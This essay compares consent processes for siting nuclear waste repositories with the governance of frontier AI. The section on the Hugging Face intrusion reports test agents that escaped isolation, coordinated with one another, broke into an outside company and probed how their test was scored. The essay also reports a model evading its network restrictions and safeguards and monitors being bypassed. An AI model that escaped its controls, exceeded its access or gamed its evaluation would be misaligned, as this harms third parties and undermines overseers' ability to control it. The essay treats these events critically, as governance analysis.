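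Oigawa has proposed land in the same city for an experimental fusion plant. He evidently isn't against large energy projects there and is judging this one by what Ibaraki would get from it, as a governor is entitled to do. Other unwanted facilities, such as incinerators and cemeteries, mostly concern their immediate neighbours, but Kitamura (2019), in *放射性廃棄物対応条例の変遷*, observes that a dispute over radioactive waste spreads well beyond the host area as soon as people think a site is possible. Most of those people live outside the host municipality, but the governor answers to all of them.

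The weakness in this process is that Japan pays for the survey before the governor has to give an answer. Hitachiomiya's survey can find excellent rock and its residents can come to support a repository, but the process will still stop if Governor Oigawa keeps his word. West Cumbria also had a willing borough and an unwilling county, but the county gave its answer before the next round of studies.

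The ministry could reply that a governor's term is short compared with a 20-year process, and that a successor who already has the survey results might decide differently. This is reasonable where a governor is undecided, but it is unlikely to work in Hokkaido, where the opposition is written into an ordinance.

### Does the grant attract the wrong applicants?

A town can collect the first ¥2 billion even if it would refuse boreholes whatever the survey found, and the ministry has said it won't ask for the money back if the process stops. Accepting a literature survey is therefore almost no evidence that a town is willing to host a repository. No mayor has admitted to taking the money with no intention of hosting. But Kataoka and Wakiyama both presented their surveys as a way to start a wider discussion, and Wakiyama was cautious from the beginning about going further.

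Making towns repay the grant if they withdraw would be worse, because it would trap the poor municipalities that most need to be able to say no. In its public leaflet *知ってほしい地層処分*, NUMO promises that towns can withdraw without penalty, which is one of the better features of the Japanese design.

The size and purpose of the first payment are harder to justify. Sweden gave its municipalities much smaller sums, earmarked for following the project and informing residents. The Japanese grant comes from a programme for developing areas that host power plants and is far larger than a town needs to follow a desk study. The government could pay for independent advisers during the literature survey and save the development money for towns that go on to drilling. Fewer towns would probably enter, but the ministry would learn more from each one that did. The Swiss survey on compensation is another reason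 to be cautious about a large early offer.

### Deciding before anyone has studied

Hitachiomiya's survey began 45 days after the government's request. Councillors had heard from the ministry and NUMO, but the city held its first briefing for residents on 23 November, more than five weeks after the survey started (*Eastern Japan City Holds Its 1st Briefing on N-Waste Survey*, 2026). NUMO's handout for the briefing explained that the mayor or the governor could stop the next stage. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the handout's main text did not mention the grant or that the governor had already refused.

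The city defends the survey by saying that it doesn't lead directly to construction. The city will hold briefings throughout the two years and go no further if residents aren't persuaded. NUMO regards the literature survey as part of a conversation with residents, and supports local forums led by an outside facilitator. It also says in a leaflet that no radioactive waste will enter the area during the surveys, and that the two Hokkaido municipalities had reported no specific cases of harm to their reputation. The government told Hitachiomiya that a survey would be useful even if the process stopped there, because it would add to public understanding and technical experience.

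Much of this is fair, because reading geological papers does no physical damage, and people learn more when a question concerns their own town. But Toyo's residents fought over the repository they thought would follow, and telling them that the first stage was harmless did not settle that dispute. The lack of physical damage is also a reason to take longer over accepting a survey, since nothing urgent depends on when it starts.

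The ministry had already shown that it could arrange meetings with residents before starting a survey. In March it planned meetings on Ogasawara's two inhabited islands within two weeks of its request to survey Minami-Torishima, because the mayor had asked for them (The Japan News, *Japan Ministry Asks to Conduct Nuclear Waste Disposal-related Survey on Tokyo’s Minami-Torishima*, 2026). The survey did not begin until May. Ogasawara's residents live far from the island under study, whereas the people of Hitachiomiya live in the area that NUMO is assessing and so had a stronger claim to be heard first.

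The Yomiuri editorial argues that government requests spare mayors some of the hostility they face when they volunteer. This is probably right, and it improves on leaving one mayor to defend a national policy alone. But the mayor still has to answer, and a request from Tokyo comes with a deadline, whereas a volunteer could set his own. A fixed period of public meetings between the request and the answer, covering both the governor's position and the grant, would keep the advantage and remove most of the haste.

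## How does frontier AI differ from a repository as something to consent to?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, lacks most of the conditions that let a community agree to host a repository. A single organization builds a repository, which stays in one place and changes slowly. Several companies compete to build frontier AI, which could harm people anywhere.

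This table lists seven conditions that made local consent possible. A difference is one of degree if companies or governments could shrink it by behaving differently, and one of kind if it comes from the technology itself.

| Condition | Repository | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bounded place | Mostly | No | Kind |
| People who can refuse without losing everything else | Usually | Rarely | Kind |
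| A problem that remains after a refusal | Yes | Only for models already released | Kind, for new models |
| One implementer without rivals | Yes | No | Degree |
| A design that stays fixed while people study it | Mostly | No | Degree |
| Decades in which to decide | Yes | No | Degree |
| A regulator with a numerical safety standard | Yes | Not yet | Degree |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test and tried to keep them off the internet, but they got around the controls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*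 (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In July, OpenAI (2026) had said the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

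Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company told law enforcement but could not say which model was behind the attack. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July and announced this the next day. It later found that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

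The known damage was limited, and Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, but OpenAI still called the incident a "warning shot". The incident is a serious problem for any consent process, because nobody could have invited Hugging Face to a meeting or a vote without knowing in advance that the agents would go there. Asking the public to approve each new product wouldn't have helped either, since this model was not going to be a product.

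### No map of the people at risk

A repository's risks travel by water and truck, along routes that people can debate before a vote. Melgund, the small community near the Canadian site, has no hosting agreement, but everyone can see that it is 12 kilometres away. In July 2026, who was at risk depended on what the agents decided to look for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that it can be unclear what effects a frontier system will have and who will bear them. The boundary problem is therefore harder for AI than for a repository, where people mostly disagree about how far the boundary should extend from a known point.

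A data centre has a physical location, and the local council may be able to refuse it. People who live nearby can reasonably bargain over noise, water and electricity, but they have no special claim to speak for everyone whose computers a model might attack.

Refusing is also less useful when it doesn't remove the risk. After Storuman's voters rejected SKB, the company left and the residents kept their electricity. Rejecting AI would have left Hugging Face just as exposed to the attack and slower to respond, because it needed AI to understand what had happened. It used models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a task it would usually expect to take days. Commercial models blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run.

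Ordinary computer users are in a similar position. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix. A Firefox user who objects to such models gets the repairs anyway, and would be at risk if somebody else's model found the flaws first. That user can vote for politicians who would restrict the technology, but cannot personally opt out of its effects.

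### What is left after a refusal?

Spent fuel stays hazardous whether or not a town accepts a repository, so residents of Eurajoki could compare burying the fuel with leaving it in the store they already had. A frontier AI model that nobody has trained leaves nothing to guard, so people can refuse to build one without having to find another way to manage the hazard.

This difference is smaller for models that already exist. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to become about as capable as its own soon. If so, the public already has a hazard to manage, and stronger models may help defenders manage it. But OpenAI sells such models, so it has an interest in this argument. The argument also supports giving defenders good tools, but it doesn't show that every new model is worth its risk.

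The same distinction is not always clear for repositories. Canada's planned repository is partly for used fuel that reactors have not yet produced, so its hosts are considering future waste as well as the cleanup of existing waste.

### Competition between developers

When Nyköping's council refused SKB, the company lost a candidate site and some time, but no competitor was waiting to build a different repository there. AI developers have rivals, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) described a growing number of laboratories producing frontier models. A public refusal that binds one company leaves the others free to continue.

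The number of participants works in opposite directions in the two cases. An implementer needs only one willing host, so more candidates improve its chances. Suppose each of the 22 Canadian communities had an independent 10 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one would agree is:

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90 per cent.

A refusal to allow a dangerous kind of AI works only if every capable developer respects it. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that the refusal holds is:

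0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent.

These probabilities are invented. A law that bound all five developers would improve the second result, so the difference is one of degree. AI development doesn't require companies to race, but no law could give an AI model's effects a fixed location.

Competition can also loosen safety standards gradually. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many developers ask how much risk a new model adds compared with some baseline, which may be the company's previous model or a rival's. If each release adds 10 per cent to the risk of the one before, ten releases multiply it by:

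1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6.

No single step looks alarming, even though the total has more than doubled. By contrast, a repository's calculated risk must stay below the same limit whatever a neighbouring country builds.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that developers and their allies use talk of an arms race with China to justify dropping safety thresholds that other dangerous technologies must meet. The paper is mostly about military AI, and much of it is polemical. But people who have to approve a project before a rival gets ahead have less freedom to say no.

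Companies can still pause work on their models or hold them back. On 20 September 2026 another OpenAI research model got around its network restrictions, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI gave something up in both cases, but it made the decisions itself and could reverse them without asking anyone outside the company.

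### Seventeen months in Oskarshamn

Oskarshamn took 17 months to decide whether SKB could carry out a desk study. Frontier AI can change a great deal in that time. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026, less than 17 months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in the company's framework. If a town had begun a review in April 2025 and taken as long as Oskarshamn, it would have finished after that announcement, having assessed models that OpenAI had since surpassed.

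Researchers who doubted SKB's copper canisters in the 1980s were still debating essentially the same canisters in 2018, so they had time to run long experiments, lose arguments and come back with better evidence. Someone who spends years studying a frontier model will probably publish after its developer has replaced it.

Even a single model can become more capable as people find new tools and methods for using it. OpenAI therefore treats a test result as the minimum a model may be able to do, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company's rules are changing too. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework.

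This is a difference of degree. A developer could freeze a model and give outsiders a year to examine it before release, and repository plans also change, as Posiva's did during licensing.

Going slower with AI would leave flaws like those in Firefox unfixed for longer. Delaying a repository also has a drawback, since it costs money, but Sweden and Finland were able to accept decades of delay because surface stores kept the fuel safe enough in the meantime. AI has no equivalent of these stores while rivals continue to release models, so the lack of time is largely a result of competition.

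### Risk limits and capability thresholds

Ziosi and colleagues point out that other industries have limits comparable to the Swedish limit for a repository, a yearly risk of one in a million. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. All these limits combine a harm with how often it may happen.

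AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two, defined for cybersecurity roughly as follows:

- **High.** The model removes obstacles that keep attackers from working on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it.
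- **Critical.** The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

The framework covers "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A threshold therefore describes what a model can do and how bad the result might be, but not how likely that result is, which also depends on who can use the model and how well the safeguards work.

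Suppose that one user in 100,000 attempts a serious attack each year and that safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts. With 10 million users, the expected number of successful attacks is:

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1 a year.

If the developer gives the same model to only 1,000 users, the number falls to:

1,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 0.0001 a year.

The figures are invented, but both releases would have the same capability rating even though one carries 10,000 times the risk of the other.

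According to its Frontier Governance Framework, which it designed to meet laws in California and the European Union, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of catastrophe and does not release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". But the rules for that decision don't set a maximum probability, and deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold involves "holistic judgment". The framework counts an incident as severe if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't specify how often such an incident would be tolerable.

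An AI company can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. CNA reported that on 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which the company rates as Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's 2025 framework required a halt at that level only until the company had specified good enough safeguards. SKB can also add protection to lower its calculated risk, but a regulator then checks the result against a limit that SKB did not choose.

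### Why is there no number for AI?

Part of the difficulty is that the risks of frontier AI are harder to measure than those of a repository. Engineers can measure how slowly water moves through clay, and that doesn't change when they improve the canister. But attackers adapt to new AI safeguards, and there have been too few AI disasters to estimate how often they occur. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, don't show up in tests of what a model can do.

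A nuclear limit would not transfer neatly even if the estimates were good. If everyone in the world ran a yearly risk of one in a million, the expected number of people harmed would be:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 a year.

The Swedish limit is reasonable partly because it applies to the few people most exposed to a leak, so almost everyone else has a far lower risk. Safety engineers distinguish this individual risk from societal risk, the chance of a single event that kills many people. Frontier AI would need a limit on societal risk as well.

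The other obstacle is that no public body has decided how much AI risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether to take it, although he suggested an upper bound for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this division of roles with AI companies that set their own risk tolerances.

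This contrast makes the nuclear side look slightly better than it was, because Östhammar's council voted on the repository but not on the one-in-a-million risk limit, which an appointed regulator had set. But that regulator was at least separate from SKB. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

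Outside investigators can help, but they don't have a regulator's powers. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises for the METR report. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the report notes any important removals. METR also says it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting choices. A nuclear regulator doesn't have this worry because it doesn't need an invitation. In November OpenAI began a wider programme with METR and three other groups, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but OpenAI runs the programme itself.

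Capability thresholds are still useful. A developer can test for them before anyone gets hurt, and OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule out that the model has. This approach is sensible when nobody can estimate the probability of disaster well, but it is much less useful to a community that wants to know how much risk it would be accepting.

### Does the repository pass its own test?

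A repository doesn't fully meet the seven conditions either. Local consent has always left out some of the people at risk, such as neighbours across a border and later generations. But a repository's regulator can identify the most exposed group in advance and set a limit to protect it, even if nobody in that group has been born yet.

SKB's figure for the repository is also less certain than it looks, given the long dispute over copper and the regulator's own doubts about calculations for the distant future. A defender of AI companies could reasonably say that an honest judgement is better than false precision. But SKB's critics could name the experiments that would prove its figure wrong, and it is hard to design an experiment that would refute an AI company's claim of "acceptable levels".

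Many hosts already had nuclear waste nearby before they agreed to anything, so refusing a repository would not have freed them from the risk. Hugging Face was in a somewhat similar position. Its business is AI, and the agents went there because they expected it to hold material related to their test. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded by calling for broad access to AI for defenders, in a statement that OpenAI published. Familiarity may make a company more tolerant of AI risks, as it seems to have made Eurajoki more tolerant of nuclear ones, but it isn't the same as agreement, as the Saugeen Ojibway Nation's vote showed.

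The public's position on frontier AI is probably closer to that of the American towns left with spent fuel beside their reactors than to Eurajoki's, because those towns can't end the risk by objecting. But they know where the fuel is and who is responsible for it, whereas Hugging Face had to wait days to learn whose agents had broken in.

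## Which parts of the siting process could be used for frontier AI?

Frontier AI developers and governments could adopt much of the process around a siting vote, such as independent advice, fixed stages and published conditions, even though no town can accept a model's risks on everyone else's behalf. Rough versions of several of these parts already exist, most set up in 2026. In nearly all of them, the developer still chooses who examines it, and the people at risk have no role.

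### Who has compared the two?

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, usually weapons or reactors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and policy. These works cover the early years of the atomic bomb, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None is about choosing a waste site or winning a host's consent. However, the review's listed search terms did not include waste, so it may have missed some relevant works.

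Applying the repository siting process to AI models appears to be new, since the closest comparisons address only related problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but it is about who should pay for a disaster. Keystone's *Consent-Based Siting* suggests using the approach for solar farms, airports and landfills, and doesn't mention AI. The proposals below are original analysis, and nobody has tested them.

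Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even where two technologies differ, because we can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The local vote is probably one such policy. Other parts of the process depend less on the technologies being similar, since paying for a second opinion doesn't require the hazard to be in a particular place.

### Experts chosen by the people at risk

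Swedish municipalities hired their own reviewers with money from a levy on the nuclear industry. The closest AI equivalent is an outside evaluator such as METR, which takes no payment from the companies it examines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate.

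Even an independent evaluator differs from Oskarshamn's advisers, because the people at risk didn't choose it. Copying the Swedish arrangement would require a compulsory levy on developers, a public body to distribute the money and a rule about who may apply. Hospitals, electricity networks and the maintainers of widely used software would be sensible first applicants, since an attack on any of them would hurt many people.

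The levy could be small. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. One per cent of Anthropic's share would come to:

$1,000,000,000 × 0.01 ÷ 5 years = $2 million a year.

That would pay for a small team, but money isn't the only difficulty. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes them admitting that the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A hospital's expert would face the same problem with less access.

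### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same. These evaluators are the closest equivalent in AI to the standing groups that followed SKB's work in Oskarshamn.

The two companies have kept the promise to different degrees. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, describes the terms. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo Research, one of the four groups at OpenAI.

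| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff have | Selected models, training data and records |
| Conversations with staff | Open, except on customer data, legal advice and model architecture | With people OpenAI has approved, or after telling OpenAI |
| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
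| What staff say | No special rule reported | Publishable only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |

The other agreements at OpenAI are narrower still. METR will examine one large training run, and Transluce, another evaluator, has six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

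thezvi welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That is a serious gap. Oskarshamn's groups could ask SKB about anything that affected the town, and they answered to an elected council.

Reviewers with limited access can still find problems. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents and found several new weaknesses.

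To make these pilots more like the Oskarshamn groups, a law would have to let a public body appoint the evaluators for fixed terms and let them talk to staff in private. It would also have to protect the staff. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

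### Decisions in stages

A siting process has designated points at which someone can stop it. AI companies have their own capability thresholds, and the US government has begun voluntary reviews of models before release, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

The government has also shown that it can suspend a model. Three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, and the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later (Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*). Because customers already had the model, the order worked more like a product recall than a decision about whether to release it.

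A staged process for AI would need a yes from a public body at four points:

1. before a developer starts an unusually large training run;
2. before the new model can use tools or reach a network, even inside the company;
3. before selected customers get it;
4. before general release.

The second point matters most, since the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. Silence should count as a no, as it did in Ignace's contract. Permission should also expire after perhaps six months, because people keep finding ways to get more out of an existing model.

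### A regulator that can refuse

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a public evaluator separate from the companies, but its role at OpenAI was much more limited than a nuclear regulator's. When it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model, it found a way around them in six hours. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A regulator with licensing powers could have withheld approval until it had properly tested that version.

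Illinois has gone further in one respect by making outside audits compulsory. Under a law signed on 6 July 2026, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). But the developer picks the auditor, and a finding that a company followed the rules doesn't establish that the remaining risk is acceptable.

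The White House accord of 29 September is weaker. Its signatories promised internal controls, outside auditing and board supervision. Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that the accord has no effective means of enforcement, and President Trump called it only "morally binding". It has still had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

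A real equivalent would need a statute, a budget that companies can't cut, and the power to refuse a model. The idea has some support in the industry. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June Amodei called for compulsory testing and an agency, similar to the American aviation regulator, that could block or withdraw models. One useful technique is to hide the evaluator's test questions from the developer, which would make it harder to prepare a model for the test. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google could not see the questions.

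### Conditions and benefits

Oskarshamn's council published 13 conditions before SKB could drill. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could bargain in a similar way because OpenAI needed their permission to restructure. They secured 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. But the officials were approving a corporate structure, and an American company doesn't need similar permission to train its next model.

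Companies have also done little to ask the public what conditions it would set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one company, apparently xAI, had asked people what level of risk they would accept.

The timing of consultation matters as much as its content. *A Sociotechnical Readiness Level Framework for the Development of Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2024) criticises even consent-based siting for offering communities a "binary menu" of accepting or rejecting a facility that engineers have already designed. Belgium's partnerships avoided this, but AI developers would repeat the mistake if they consulted people about a finished model. A regulator would have to publish its conditions before a company commits money to training. It could adopt Oskarshamn's best condition by collecting the research that contradicts the developer's claims.

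Benefits are the least developed part of the process for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a public fund that would share the profits of AI, according to an article in Resources, a magazine on environmental economics. The article suggests a tax on AI use and compares the fund with those that Norway and Alaska built from oil revenue. But no contract entitles anyone to a payment, and the fund would not be tied to anyone's consent.

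It is worth keeping payment separate from approval. A national dividend that depended on approving a dangerous technology would repeat the mistake of South Bruce's bonus for saying yes, on a much larger scale. Somebody who had just lost a job to AI could hardly afford to vote no. Guaranteed compensation for harm would be easier to defend. Hatz describes proposals to apply nuclear liability rules to AI. These rules typically make the plant's operator responsible for damage and require insurance.

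### Data centres do have a host

Local consent can work for decisions about a data centre's land, water, power and noise, though many neighbours would refuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* cites polling in which 70 per cent of Americans oppose having a data centre nearby, which makes data centres less popular than nuclear facilities.

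In October 2026 the council of Archbald, a borough in Pennsylvania, unanimously refused a campus of 14 data centre buildings on 578 acres. WVIA's *Archbald council unanimously denies zoning for hyperscale data center campus in borough* describes several features of a good siting process. The council held nine public hearings between January and September. The developer's side called nine witnesses, and opponents hired their own public health expert, who estimated that the 588 diesel backup generators could cause $3 million to $124 million of health damage a year. From this wide range, residents learned that the harm was uncertain as well as possibly large.

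However, Archbald's council had narrower power than a host community such as Eurajoki, which could turn down a repository for any reason. The council had to decide whether the campus met Archbald's zoning rules. The developer's lawyer told councillors that it did, and residents expect an appeal. The council gave no reasons for its decision because of possible litigation.

Data centre companies could offer towns much more. The Federation of American Scientists recommends community benefit agreements, which are binding contracts negotiated before construction. IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) also supports them but warns that they depend on a community's bargaining power. *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2026) proposes citizens' assemblies, in which a group of residents hears from experts and writes recommendations, and argues that legitimacy is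 much easier to build at the start. All of these would be stronger if the town also had the right to refuse, without giving reasons, until a stated date.

None of this would amount to consent to the models. Archbald's councillors had no authority to consider what a model trained there might do to people elsewhere. A town that approves the buildings doesn't know which models will run in them over the next 20 years. Rejecting the buildings keeps the noise away, but the developer can still train the same model somewhere else.

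IHRB sees local anger about data centres and unease about frontier AI as symptoms of the same failure, in which a few companies decide and everyone else lives with the result. The diagnosis is fair, but the two problems have different remedies. Enough local refusals could also slow AI down, and Resources cites an estimate that opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of American data centres. But this would restrict harmless models along with dangerous ones, for reasons unrelated to what the models can do.

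### How would anyone measure "strong public buy-in"?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in". These two conditions resemble the regulator's judgement and the host's willingness in repository siting, and keeping them separate is sensible. But the statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in".

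The siting record shows how much depends on the definition. Eurajoki's council approved the repository by a large majority, but fewer than half of the residents surveyed eight years later agreed with disposal there. Turnout matters as well. If a referendum needs 60 per cent of the votes and half the electorate takes part, approval could come from:

0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent of the electorate.

A government that wanted a measurable test could fix these points before anyone campaigned:

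- **The question.** It names the kind of system and what developers could do with it.
- **The evidence.** The regulator publishes its safety finding and the best contrary research at least a year before the vote.
- **The threshold.** The law sets a share of the vote and a minimum turnout.
- **A refusal.** The ban stays in place, and nobody can call another vote for several years. The Mescalero Apache voted again after five weeks.

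The last point assumes that a ban exists, but none does as of late 2026. The boundary problem is also at its hardest here, because a country that votes no still bears the risk if its neighbour votes yes. Separate national votes would therefore protect people only under a treaty that made each country wait for the others. Persuasion's article argues for a treaty banning superintelligence outright, but a treaty that allowed for later approval would still have to specify how many countries could block approval, which no siting process has had to decide.

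### Delay, capture and public relations

Many people in the industry would object that rivals keep working while the public deliberates. Amodei, whose company is one of the competitors, makes a related complaint in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The objection is strong against a referendum on every model, but much weaker against most of the other parts, since grants, audits and embedded evaluators can run while development continues.

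Stopping points delay development, and a company that accepts them alone will fall behind. But Gilman reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, have said they would stop if everyone else did. That suggests some developers would tolerate a pause that also bound their competitors. Such a pause would not bind a developer in a country that refused to join.

Critics on the left suspect that AI companies want regulation for their own benefit. nuclear-news' *The Superintelligence Racket* (2026), a repost of an essay by Alberto Toscano, argues that warnings of catastrophe help the leading firms get rules that favour them. Illinois's revenue threshold partly addresses this concern by sparing smaller competitors the cost of the audits.

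AI companies can influence their evaluators more easily than they can influence the law. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the teams that assess it. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its own arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is a good one, but it counts against the present system because bank examiners work for the state and banks don't choose them.

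Companies could also use the language of consent as public relations. The Institute for Human Rights and Business finds that communities near data centres often report being consulted but rarely feel heard. An AI developer could easily hold a citizens' assembly on AI risk, ignore its conclusions and still use it for publicity. The best protection is to make the company publish, before the first meeting, which of its decisions the participants can change and what it will do if they object. If they can't change any, the company should call the exercise a consultation rather than a consent process.
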